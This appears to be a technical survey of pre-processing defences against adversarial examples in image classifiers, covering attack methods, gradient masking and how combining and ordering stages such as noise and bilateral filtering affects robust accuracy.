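# Combining pre-processing defences against adversarial examples: interaction, order and cost

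## Adversarial examples, pre-processing stages and the ways to combine them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a classifier labels a picture of a dog correctly, but after an attacker adds a faint pattern that a person would not notice, it labels the picture "ostrich". Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in image classifiers in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) lists later cases in object detection, object tracking and scene segmentation.

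Pre-processing defences modify the input instead of retraining the model, as some other defences do. They blur the input, compress it, add noise to it or try to reconstruct it, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern before the input reaches the model. Each such operation is a stage, and several stages applied in sequence form a pipeline. Most experiments on pipelines use image classifiers, so "input" here means an image, which is a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after rescaling.

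### The perturbation budget

Write $f$ for the classifier and $x$ for the original image. An adversarial example $x'$ satisfies two conditions, in the form that Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, give them:

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad d(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

The second condition is needed because without it an attacker could replace the dog with a picture of an ostrich. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $d$ measures the size of the change. Three choices of $d$ are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed.

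An L-infinity budget of 8/255, a usual choice for small images, lets an attacker move every colour value by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. If all of them move the full distance, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. A common L2 budget for the same images is 0.51, which is between two and three levels per value when spread evenly. Budgets under different norms are therefore not interchangeable, and neither are the attacks. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) found that one L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10 images altered 99% of the pixels by at most about three levels, while the L0 version of the same attack altered about 2% of the pixels by as much as two thirds of the full scale.

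To find a perturbation, an attacker normally uses the model's own gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method. It starts from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss $L$, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

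$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the pulling back.

Two percentages describe a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a specified attack with a specified budget. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked an undefended DINOv2, a widely used pretrained vision model, using PGD with a budget of only 3/255, and its accuracy fell from 94.89% to zero.

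### Static and adaptive attackers

Robust accuracy depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. A static attacker builds adversarial examples without accounting for the defence, usually by attacking the bare model $f$. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole defended system.

Xu and colleagues give an example in which a static attacker does much worse than one who knows about the defence. The defence turns every pixel of a greyscale image black or white, with a cutoff at 0.5. A static attacker who shifts pixels by 0.3 achieves little on a picture of a handwritten digit, because most of its pixels are already nearly black or nearly white and stay on the same side of the cutoff. An attacker who knows about the cutoff can submit an image made entirely of values 0.49 and 0.51, which looks plain grey to a person but which the defence turns into any black-and-white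 picture the attacker chooses.

The literature uses several overlapping and inconsistent sets of terms for what an attacker knows. "White-box" and "black-box" mostly describe knowledge of the model, from complete to none. Guo and colleagues have a "gray-box" attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters but not that a defence exists, so this attacker is static despite knowing the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "white-box" for an adaptive attacker, who has both the model and the defence but not the random numbers that the defence will draw at test time. Belousov and colleagues call the static attacker "oblivious" and the adaptive one "informed".

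Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence eliminated 60% of strong gray-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the same family of defences adaptively, on the same image dataset (ImageNet), and brought accuracy to 0%. They point out that no number of failed attacks can prove a defence works, since a single successful one refutes it. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and it can be a very loose one if the attacker was static.

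### The basic stages

**Bit-depth reduction** rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. For $i$ bits, Xu and colleagues multiply a value between 0 and 1 by $2^i - 1$, round to the nearest whole number and divide by $2^i - 1$ again. Three bits leave eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. The pixel of value 120 comes out as 109. If the attacker lowers it to 112, it still comes out as 109. If the attacker raises it to 128, it crosses the rounding threshold at 127.5 and comes out as 146, so a change of 8 grows to about 36. Rounding therefore erases most small changes but magnifies a few. It is meant for perturbations that change many values slightly (L-infinity and L2), and it does almost nothing about a few large changes. The image loses soft gradation of colour. With four bits per channel, the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model in *Feature Squeezing* fell from 94.84% to 93.11%.

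**Mean and Gaussian blur** replace each pixel by an average of its neighbourhood. The mean filter weights all neighbours equally. The Gaussian filter lets the weight fall with distance:

$$I_{\text{out}}(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q \in \Omega} I(q)\, G_{\sigma_s}(\lVert p-q\rVert),$$

where $\Omega$ is the neighbourhood of pixel $p$, $G_{\sigma_s}$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma_s$, and $W_p$ makes the weights sum to one. Both filters target perturbations that vary quickly from pixel to pixel, since these largely cancel in the average. A single pixel raised by 8 leaves a trace of less than 1 after a 3×3 mean filter. A whole patch raised by 8 passes through unharmed. Fine texture and sharp edges are the price.

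**The median filter** also slides a window over the image, but it replaces the centre pixel with the median of the window. If nine pixels have a value of 50 and an attacker changes one to 255, the mean rises to about 73 but the median stays at 50. The filter therefore suits L0 attacks, whose scattered extreme pixels resemble salt-and-pepper noise. Against four static L0 attacks on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that a 2×2 median filter raised accuracy from 0% to between 76% and 88%. It keeps large edges fairly well but removes thin lines and small details, and clean accuracy fell to 89.29%, a much larger drop than bit-depth reduction caused. Xu and colleagues also tested a related filter, non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wide area of the image rather than adjacent pixels.

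**The bilateral filter** is a Gaussian blur with a second condition: a neighbour counts only if it is near and also similar in value. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, give it as

$$I_{\text{out}}(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q \in \Omega} I(q)\, G_{\sigma_s}(\lVert p-q\rVert)\, G_{\sigma_r}(|I(p)-I(q)|).$$

With a tolerance $\sigma_r$ of 25 levels, a neighbour that differs by 8 keeps 95% of its weight, so the filter averages away small perturbations as a blur would. A neighbour across an edge 100 levels high keeps only about 0.03%, so the edge survives. The filter smooths low-amplitude variation on smooth surfaces, but it also removes faint texture, because texture and adversarial perturbations can both appear as small differences between neighbours. It leaves a lone pixel with an extreme value almost unchanged, because no neighbour is close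 to it in value, whereas a median filter removes such pixels.

**JPEG compression** takes more steps. The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour channels at reduced resolution. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients $C(u,v)$. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from completely flat to rapidly alternating. Next comes quantisation, where most of the information disappears:

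$$\hat{C}(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right).$$

The step sizes $Q(u,v)$ are small for slow patterns and large for fast ones. At quality 75, the setting that Guo and colleagues use, common software has a step of 8 for a block's average brightness and about 50 for the fastest pattern, so a coefficient for that pattern becomes zero if it is below about 25 in magnitude. The decoder reverses the encoding steps but cannot recover what rounding removed. JPEG is thus a kind of bit-depth reduction on frequencies instead of pixels. It is meant to remove weak, rapidly varying perturbations, but it also removes picture detail of the same kind. At low quality it also leaves visible block edges.

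**Added Gaussian noise** is the only one of these stages that adds something to the image. Each value receives an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 5.5, roughly three times that of the longest perturbation allowed by a budget of 8/255. Yet its component along any one direction fixed in advance is only about 0.1, so it almost never cancels the perturbation. When noise helps, it is because the region of misclassified images around the attacked one is thin and a random step leads out of it. The stage is meant for finely tuned perturbations that stop working when anything else changes. Noise obscures fine detail, and an ordinary model performs poorly on grainy input, which is why Stalder and colleagues add noise during training as well as at test time.

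**Learned denoisers** are neural networks that estimate the clean image from a corrupted one. Some are autoencoders, which compress the image into a short code and rebuild it. Others are diffusion models, which learned to generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Purification methods add noise to the image and then use the diffusion model to remove it. Learned denoisers are meant to do more than a fixed filter, by removing anything that does not belong in a natural image, whatever its shape. But the network may rebuild the wrong detail, it takes far more computing time than a blur, and, as Stalder and colleagues note, an attacker can construct adversarial examples for the denoiser itself.

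Belousov and colleagues measured several of these stages one at a time on DINOv2. The table below gives their results for classification with a budget of 3/255 and static attackers. The second attack, SIA (structure invariant attack), averages its gradient over many randomly resized, rotated and noisy copies of the image, so the perturbation has a good chance of surviving later processing.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, SIA |
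|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| JPEG | 94.63% | 52.69% | 2.75% |
| Rounding to 3 levels per channel | 85.85% | 80.08% | 65.66% |
| Gaussian blur (σ = 3) | 90.83% | 88.60% | 69.72% |
| Diffusion denoiser, low noise | 95.54% | 46.26% | 2.23% |
| Diffusion denoiser, high noise | 80.60% | 79.42% | 79.42% |

JPEG and the gentle denoiser barely reduce accuracy on clean images and seem reasonably effective against PGD, but SIA defeats both even when the attacker doesn't know they are in use. With the strong denoiser, attacks barely affect accuracy, but the classifier gets nearly a fifth of images wrong whether or not they have been attacked. Plain blur does better than its reputation suggests.

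### Three ways of joining stages

Call the stages $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k$. Joined in series, they give the prediction

$$f(t_k(\dots t_2(t_1(x))\dots)),$$

where $t_1$ acts first and every later stage works on what the earlier ones have left. This is a pipeline in the strict sense. The model runs once, and the damage that the stages do to clean images can pile up.

A defender can also run the stages in parallel. The model classifies $x$, $t_1(x)$, $t_2(x)$ and so on separately, and the defender compares the predictions. Feature squeezing does this and flags the input as suspect if the predictions differ strongly. No stage has to process an image that another stage has already degraded, but the model has to run once for every version of the image, and the defence may reject the input instead of labelling it.

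The defender can also draw stages at random from a pool for each input. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) studies this approach with a pool of 33 transformations. The adaptive attacker knows the pool and the selection probabilities, but not which transformations are drawn for a given input.

### How an adaptive attacker gets through

If every stage in a pipeline is differentiable, an adaptive attacker can run PGD on the pipeline and model together as if they were one network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the examples of cropping, which only selects pixels, and rescaling, which is a linear operation. The same applies to Gaussian blur.

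Bit-depth reduction and JPEG both round values, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The gradient through either step is therefore zero almost everywhere, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model looks robust because the attack's gradients are useless or misleading, but the adversarial examples still exist. Guo and colleagues counted non-differentiable and random operations among the strengths of their defences.

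Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with the rounding. The attacker sends the image through the real stage $t$ on the way forward, but on the way back, when computing the gradient, puts a smooth stand-in in its place. Since a sensible stage returns an image close to the one it received, the stand-in can be as crude as "output equals input", which gives

$$\nabla_x f(t(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=t(\hat{x})} .$$

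Expectation over transformation (EOT) lets an attacker handle randomness in a defence. A gradient computed for one draw of the noise may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws and steps in the averaged direction. This works for both added noise and random choices of stage, but it requires many more passes through the model.

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques, and another for stages that run long optimisation loops, to examine nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference as robust to white-box attack. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

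AutoAttack is an attempt to make such testing routine. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it as a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. A variant for randomised pipelines includes EOT, and Stalder and colleagues report results for both the standard version and this variant. Neither replaces an attack designed for a particular pipeline.

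### Why mixing looks promising

Input transformations are appealing partly because they need no access to the model's weights and, in the words of Belousov and colleagues, "can be swapped or combined freely". Adversarial training, the main alternative, adds adversarial examples to the training data, which takes a lot of computation and is impossible for someone who has only a finished model.

The better reason to combine stages is that they remove different kinds of perturbation. Xu and colleagues tested one-bit rounding and a 3×3 median filter on handwritten digits. Against an L-infinity attack, rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the median filter raised it to only 43% to 46%. Against the L0 version of the attack, accuracy was 0% with rounding and 59% to 67% with the median filter. A defender who does not know which attack to expect would therefore want both. However, these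 results come from static attackers, on 100 images per attack. An adaptive attacker can search for a perturbation that beats the two stages in sequence, and it is an open question how much harder that search is than one against the better stage alone.

Stalder and colleagues offer a geometric argument that noise and a filter together should be harder to attack than either alone. The images within the attacker's budget form a ball around the clean image, and the misclassified ones occupy a small part of it. A filter shrinks any deviation from the clean image, so it defeats attacks that need most of the budget, but it fails if a thin filament of misclassified images reaches close to the clean image. Noise easily moves an image out of a thin filament but fails against a thick region. To beat both defences, the misclassified region would have to be both thick and close to the clean image, which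 is harder to arrange for a fixed total volume. The argument assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which Stalder and colleagues concede no real filter does. Its main part also treats noise and the filter separately, without their interaction.

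## Measuring whether two stages help each other: noise with a bilateral filter

In work presented at CVPR in June 2026, Stalder and colleagues put this geometric argument into formulas and then tested it on trained networks. They compared versions of a classifier with no defence, noise alone, a bilateral filter alone, and both.

### The argument in formulas

The analysis starts from the adversarial volume of an image $x$:

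$$V_a(x) = \int_{B(x,r)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(z) \neq h(z) = f(x)\big]\,dz .$$

Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball of all images within distance $r$ of $x$, and $h$ gives the label a person would choose. The integral measures the volume of the region in the ball where the network $f$ is wrong but a person still sees the original class. Stalder and colleagues hold this volume fixed and ask which shape of the region would harm each defence most.

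They write the ideal filter, which leaves clean images unchanged, as a smooth function $\varphi$. For a small perturbation $a$ this gives

$$\varphi(x+a) \approx x + J a ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the filter's derivatives at $x$. If the filter halves every deviation, an attacker with budget $r$ can move the image that the network receives by only $r/2$. The attacker therefore needs a misclassified region that comes closer to $x$ than that. Stalder and colleagues assume that any such region joins up with the wrong side of the decision boundary outside the ball, and that the boundary has a maximum curvature $c$, so the region cannot be infinitely thin. The cheapest shape is then a straight tube running inwards from the edge of the ball, and there is enough volume for it when

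$$V_a(x) > r\,(1-\lambda_{\min})\,S_{D-1}(c^{-1/2}) .$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in the image, and $S_{D-1}(c^{-1/2})$ is the cross-section of the thinnest possible tube. The smallest eigenvalue of $J$, $\lambda_{\min}$, is the factor by which the filter scales the direction it damps most.

This condition favours the filter, because an attacker would pick the direction that the filter damps least. For real smoothing filters, the factor in that direction is close to 1, because a uniformly raised patch passes through almost unchanged. A tube in that direction needs hardly any length, and the filter offers little protection against it.

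Noise has the opposite weakness. The attacker submits $x+a$, the defence adds random noise $\varepsilon$, and the attack succeeds only if the result still lies in the misclassified region $A$. For a fixed volume, the best region for the attacker is a solid ball centred on $x+a$. If $\rho$ is the radius of that ball, then

$$\Pr[x+a+\varepsilon \in A] \le 1 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right),$$

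where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise summed over all values in the image.

With both defences in place, the attacker has to use some of the volume for a tube that gets close enough to $x$ to beat the filter. Only the rest is available for a ball to counter the noise, so $\rho$ shrinks and the bound falls. If the tube uses all the volume, no ball is possible.

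Besides an ideal filter, the derivation assumes that the network classifies every clean image correctly and with high certainty, that the classes are well separated, and that the misclassified region barely extends beyond the ball. The last assumption does not fit the experiments. Stalder and colleagues used noise with a variance of 0.032 per value, which gives it a length of about 9.9 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation within a budget of 8/255 has a length of at most about 1.74. The noise therefore moves the image far outside the ball, and the formula would limit the attacker's success rate to about 14%. In practice, their strongest attack on the noise-only network succeeded on more than four fifths of the images that the network classified correctly without the attack.

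A likely reason is that the misclassified region extends well past the edge of the ball. If the region is broad and its boundary is nearly flat, random noise mostly moves the image parallel to the boundary and leaves it on the wrong side. The geometry is still a reasonable motive for trying the two stages together, but it does not predict the pair's accuracy or imply that the joint gain should exceed the sum of the separate gains.

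### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The test network was EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional classifier, trained for 80 epochs on ordinary images. Each version used its own pre-processing in both training and testing. The noise had a standard deviation of about 46 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly six times the largest change the attacker could make to any single value. The bilateral filter ran ten times, with a tolerance of about 25 levels on the first pass and 13 on the later ones.

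Stalder and colleagues ran five attacks. Three had an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or roughly 8/255:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) takes a single step along the gradient.
- The attack labelled L∞ is APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with ten steps.
- The EOT attack is PGD with 50 steps and two draws of the noise per step.

The L2 attack is APGD again, with ten steps and a budget of 0.51. The C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack has no fixed budget and searches for a small L2 perturbation that changes the prediction. The pre-processing is an extra layer in the network, so these attacks compute gradients through it. This makes them adaptive, although only the EOT attack accounts for the randomness.

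| Network | Clean | FGSM | L∞ | EOT | L2 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Bilateral filter only | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Noise only | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% | 43.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% |

The filter alone gives almost no protection against the L∞, EOT and C&W attacks. Applying it after the noise gives higher robust accuracy than noise alone under all five attacks, by 4.2 to 11.1 points, and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. Filtering before adding the noise gave lower robust accuracy in every column.

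The undefended network classifies only 74.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.84% for the CIFAR-10 model that Xu and colleagues used. The combination of noise and a bilateral filter might behave differently on a more accurate classifier.

### Three rules for what to expect

Stalder and colleagues describe the combined gain as supralinear, meaning larger than the sum of the separate gains. Whether this means the stages interact depends on the rule used to predict the pair's accuracy from the results of each stage alone. Let $p_0$ be the accuracy without a defence, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ the accuracies with each stage alone.

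Stalder and colleagues predict the pair's result by adding each stage's separate gain to the baseline, which gives $p_a + p_b - p_0$. Under FGSM, the filter alone adds 6.5 points and the noise alone adds 19.3, so the predicted result is 3.5 + 6.5 + 19.3 = 29.3%, but the pair reached 33.9%.

Another rule treats the stages as independent safeguards. The undefended network gets 96.5% of the attacked images wrong. The filter reduces that to 90.0%, which is 93.3% of the original errors, and the noise reduces it to 77.2%, or 80.0% of them. If the two rescue images independently, 93.3% of 80.0% of the errors remain:

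$$1 - \frac{(1-p_a)(1-p_b)}{1-p_0} = 1 - \frac{0.900 \times 0.772}{0.965} = 28.0\% .$$

Statisticians often convert percentages to odds, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ of right answers to wrong ones. The odds are 0.036 without a defence, 0.111 with the filter and 0.295 with the noise, so the filter multiplies the odds by about 3.1 and the noise by about 8.1. Applying both factors gives odds of 0.905, or a predicted accuracy of 47.5%. The pair's measured accuracy is well below this prediction.

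The same arithmetic for all five attacks gives:

| Prediction for the pair | FGSM | L∞ | EOT | L2 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding gains | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.0% | 60.2% | 42.9% |
| Independent failures | 28.0% | 26.1% | 12.9% | 55.0% | 42.9% |
| Multiplied odds | 47.5% | 63.3% | 45.2% | 91.0% | 38.6% |
| Observed | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% |

So "more than the sum" holds for four of the five attacks on the scale Stalder and colleagues chose, but for only one on the odds scale. Under the L2 attack, even the two more modest rules give opposite signs for the interaction.

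However, the odds rule is unreliable for data like these. It divides by the odds of the undefended network, which are almost zero and poorly measured. Under the L∞ attack, that network scored 0.2%, give or take 0.4 points. If the true figure were 0.6%, the predicted accuracy for the pair would drop from 63.3% to 36.4%, almost exactly the measured result. The rule also leaves out clean accuracy, so it predicts 91.0% under the L2 attack for a network that classifies only 67.9% of clean images correctly. Adding gains can overpredict for the same reason. In a further test, with random noise on the images instead of an attack, either stage alone raised accuracy from 31.9% to about 60%. Adding the two gains predicts 89.7%, but the pair reached 59.6%.

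Whichever scale is used, the two stages seem to achieve something together that neither does alone, at least against these attacks. Under the L∞ attack, the filter-only network classifies 1.0% of images correctly and the noise-only network 25.5%. Even if these were entirely different images, at most 26.5% would be classified correctly with one stage or the other. The pair classifies 36.5% correctly, so at least 10% of images are classified correctly only when both stages are present. The same calculation gives about 6% under the EOT attack and 1% under FGSM. The comparison is imperfect because these figures are averages over networks trained separately, and the attacker computes a new perturbation for each network.

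### How hard the attacks tried

The L∞ attack does less damage than FGSM when the defence includes noise. It leaves 25.5% accuracy against 22.8% for FGSM on the noise-only network, and 36.5% against 33.9% on the pair. This is odd because the L∞ attack takes ten steps where FGSM takes one, within the same budget, so it should do at least as much damage, as it does on the undefended network. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which examines errors in a published evaluation, lists the same reversal among the checks that evaluation failed. Here the cause is probably the noise, since the L∞ attack computes each gradient from a single random draw and may follow it in a poor direction.

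The EOT attack does much better, cutting the pair's accuracy from 36.5% to 18.9% and the pair's lead over noise alone from 11.0 points to 6.9. Part of the difference may come from taking 50 steps instead of ten. Stalder and colleagues also tested a network with a fast form of adversarial training and no added noise. Its accuracy fell from 48.1% under the L∞ attack to 40.3% under the EOT attack, so ten steps were apparently too few even without randomness.

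Two draws per step is not many for noise this strong. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) evaluates a different randomised defence on CIFAR-10 using five draws, five restarts and up to 100 steps. It also compares gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, a gradient-free random search. Square Attack left 81.81% accuracy, while the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences left 76.63%. This is the expected order, because a random search should normally do less damage than an attack that can follow useful gradients. The opposite order would suggest gradient masking. The EfficientNet comparison of noise, filter and pair lacks this check because it includes no gradient-free attack.

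More filtering at test time raised accuracy under attack further. With 50 passes instead of ten and no change in training, the pair reached 30.8% under the EOT attack, while clean accuracy fell to 67.4%. The extra passes may shrink the perturbation more. They also mean the attacker has to backpropagate through 50 filters in a row, which could weaken the attack without making adversarial examples any rarer. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two effects. The fast adversarially trained network still did better under the EOT attack (40.3%) and on clean images (71.0%), but far worse under C&W (20.9%, against 56.6% for the pair).

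Past experience suggests that all these upper bounds may be loose. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried their own adaptive attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) notes that stronger attacks later broke almost all the defences in this line of work.

### Imagenet10, where the joint gain disappears

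Stalder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Imagenet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes with 1,300 images each. The L-infinity budget was about 4/255. The last column gives accuracy under TABPDA, an attack they designed against their own defence.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | L∞ | EOT | TABPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.9% | 33.6% | 10.9% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Bilateral filter only | 86.7% | 42.9% | 27.0% | 28.1% | 30.7% |
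| Noise only | 87.4% | 45.3% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 86.6% | 46.0% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 39.0% |

Noise with a bilateral filter is no better than noise alone. The differences range from 0.6 points worse to 1.0 point better, which is within the spread of two to three points between runs. Adding the two stages' separate gains would predict 54.3% under the L∞ attack, 16 points above the actual result, and the other two rules also predict too high a result.

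The two stages may add little to each other because they correct the classification of largely the same images. Stalder and colleagues instead suspect saturation, where each stage already works so well that little is left for the other to add. However, clean accuracy cannot be the limit, because robust accuracy under the L∞ attack is nearly 50 points lower.

The settings changed along with the dataset. The noise had about three times the variance used on CIFAR-10, and the filter changed even more. Its first pass had a tolerance of 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the budget implies, no two pixels differ by enough to exceed it, so the first pass is practically a plain 5×5 mean filter. The later passes, with a tolerance of 0.5, also smooth across most edges. The Imagenet10 experiment therefore combines strong noise with something close to ordinary blur. It shows that the CIFAR-10 result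 does not carry over automatically, but not whether the pictures, the noise or the filter made the difference.

### Adding the pair to adversarially trained networks

The highest scores come from combining the two stages with adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues used wide residual networks (WRNs), a common architecture in robustness research, and added synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training data. In the table, the two numbers after "WRN" are the network's depth and width. The networks without pre-processing are deterministic, so their standard AutoAttack score is also the comparison for the EOT variant. The plain WRN-82-12 and WRN-94-16 scores come from earlier work.

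| Network | Noise and filter | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | no | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WRN-28-4 | yes | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | no | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | yes | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | no | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | yes | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
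| WRN-82-12 | no | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WRN-82-12 | yes | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WRN-94-16, previous best | no | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

On the three smaller configurations, the pair adds 8 to 9 points under standard AutoAttack. Under the EOT variant, which is the fairer test for a defence that adds noise, the gains are 4.1 to 6.5 points. The largest network gains only 1.6 points and loses nearly three points of clean accuracy. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of that loss to slight differences in training and to using only a third as much synthetic data as the earlier work.

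Their claim to have beaten the previous best network depends on the standard attack, where they lead by 74.32% to 73.71%. With the EOT variant, their score is 73.00% and they no longer lead. Neither difference means much, because these are single training runs. The saving in computation is more substantial, as their largest network needed about 35% of the training operations of the previous best.

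None of these networks has noise alone or the filter alone, so the table shows that the pair adds something to adversarial training, but not whether the two stages help each other there. Noise might account for nearly all the gain, as it did on Imagenet10. Stalder and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks as networks and training budgets grow. They suggest that robust accuracy may be nearing a ceiling, or that large networks learn similar smoothing by themselves.

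### The suspicion of gradient masking

The pre-processing helped most against attacks not seen in training, namely L2 perturbations and budgets above 8/255. Stalder and colleagues found this suspicious and believe that at least part of the gain comes from gradient masking in the bilateral filter.

They built TABPDA (true average BPDA) to find out. It computes gradients on an image that has been filtered but has no added noise. They reason that because the noise has a mean of zero, this image is what the pre-processing produces on average, so the attacker can use it instead of averaging many random draws. Under this attack, the unusually large advantage at high budgets disappeared. At the standard budget, the pre-processing still raised the accuracy of the two smaller networks by at least 5.5 points under every attack in this comparison, including TABPDA. They conclude that a substantial part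 of the improvement is genuine.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the reasoning about averages is exact only for a linear filter, and a bilateral filter is nonlinear. Second, noise of 46 levels drastically changes the weights of a bilateral filter with a tolerance of 13 to 25, so the average of many filtered noisy images differs from the filtered noiseless image.

The other reason is that TABPDA is weaker than the L∞ and EOT attacks on every network in the Imagenet10 results. Even on the undefended network, which has no pre-processing to get around, it leaves 16.1% accuracy, while the L∞ attack leaves 10.9%. With only ten steps, it may miss stronger adversarial examples. An adaptive attack should do more damage than any general-purpose one, which is another item on the checklist in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. Some gain remains under TABPDA, but this is therefore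 only modest evidence that the gain is real. A better test would run many more steps, average over many draws and try several approximations of the filter. No independent group seems to have published such a test yet.

### Systematic tests of pairs

Noise and a bilateral filter are only one pair of defences, and Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) tried to examine combinations more systematically in *Landseer*. They surveyed 35 defences and got 11 to work in a common framework, which generated more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. Few of the defences process inputs, and most protect against dangers other than adversarial examples, such as poisoned training data, model theft or leaks of private records.

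The framework compares each combination with the same combination minus one defence. A change in either direction is negligible below 2%, moderate from 2% to 5%, and severe above 5%. This is a weaker test than requiring the pair's gain to exceed the sum of the two separate gains, and it is closer to what a defender needs to know. By this standard, adding the bilateral filter to noise is a severe improvement on CIFAR-10, with a gain of 6.9 points under the EOT attack, but makes no difference on Imagenet10.

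Sharma and colleagues found conflicts in eight of 15 pairs of defences that other researchers had already studied, including all six pairs with a defence against adversarial examples. Adversarial training, for instance, tends to suppress the watermark that an owner has built into a model to prove theft. Predictions made without experiments were unreliable. One earlier model of defence conflicts had predicted that adversarial training and the removal of backdoors (hidden triggers planted through poisoned data) would work together, but they interfered with each other in both its creators' experiments and the Landseer runs.

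The closest case to a pre-processing pipeline is adversarial training combined with MagNet, an autoencoder placed in front of the classifier. Together they scored more than 5% better on robustness than either did alone. Sharma and colleagues do not say which attack they used, so the score could come from a static attack that ignored the autoencoder.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present *AMULET*, a library for studying how a defence against one danger affects a model's exposure to others. They do not test pairs of input filters, but one of their experiments suggests that any interaction should be measured at more than one attack strength. They planted a backdoor in a language model with three billion parameters and trained it with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training record. With 67 poisoned records, private training at its strictest setting cut the backdoor's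 success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 records, the backdoor still worked 98.6% of the time. Testing only one of these strengths would have given the wrong idea of the defence. The sums that Stalder and colleagues report for noise and filter also come from one attack strength per column.

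## How the order of stages changes the result

On CIFAR-10, Stalder and colleagues got better results by adding noise before the bilateral filter than after it. Some pairs of stages commute, meaning that $t_2(t_1(x)) = t_1(t_2(x))$ for every image $x$, so their order doesn't affect the result.

### Stages that can be swapped

Mean and Gaussian blurs give the same result in either order, except within a few pixels of the border. Each blur replaces a pixel with a fixed weighted average of its neighbours, and combining the two gives every neighbour the same total weight whichever blur comes first. Near the border, a filter has to make up values for neighbours outside the image, and those values depend on the previous filter's output.

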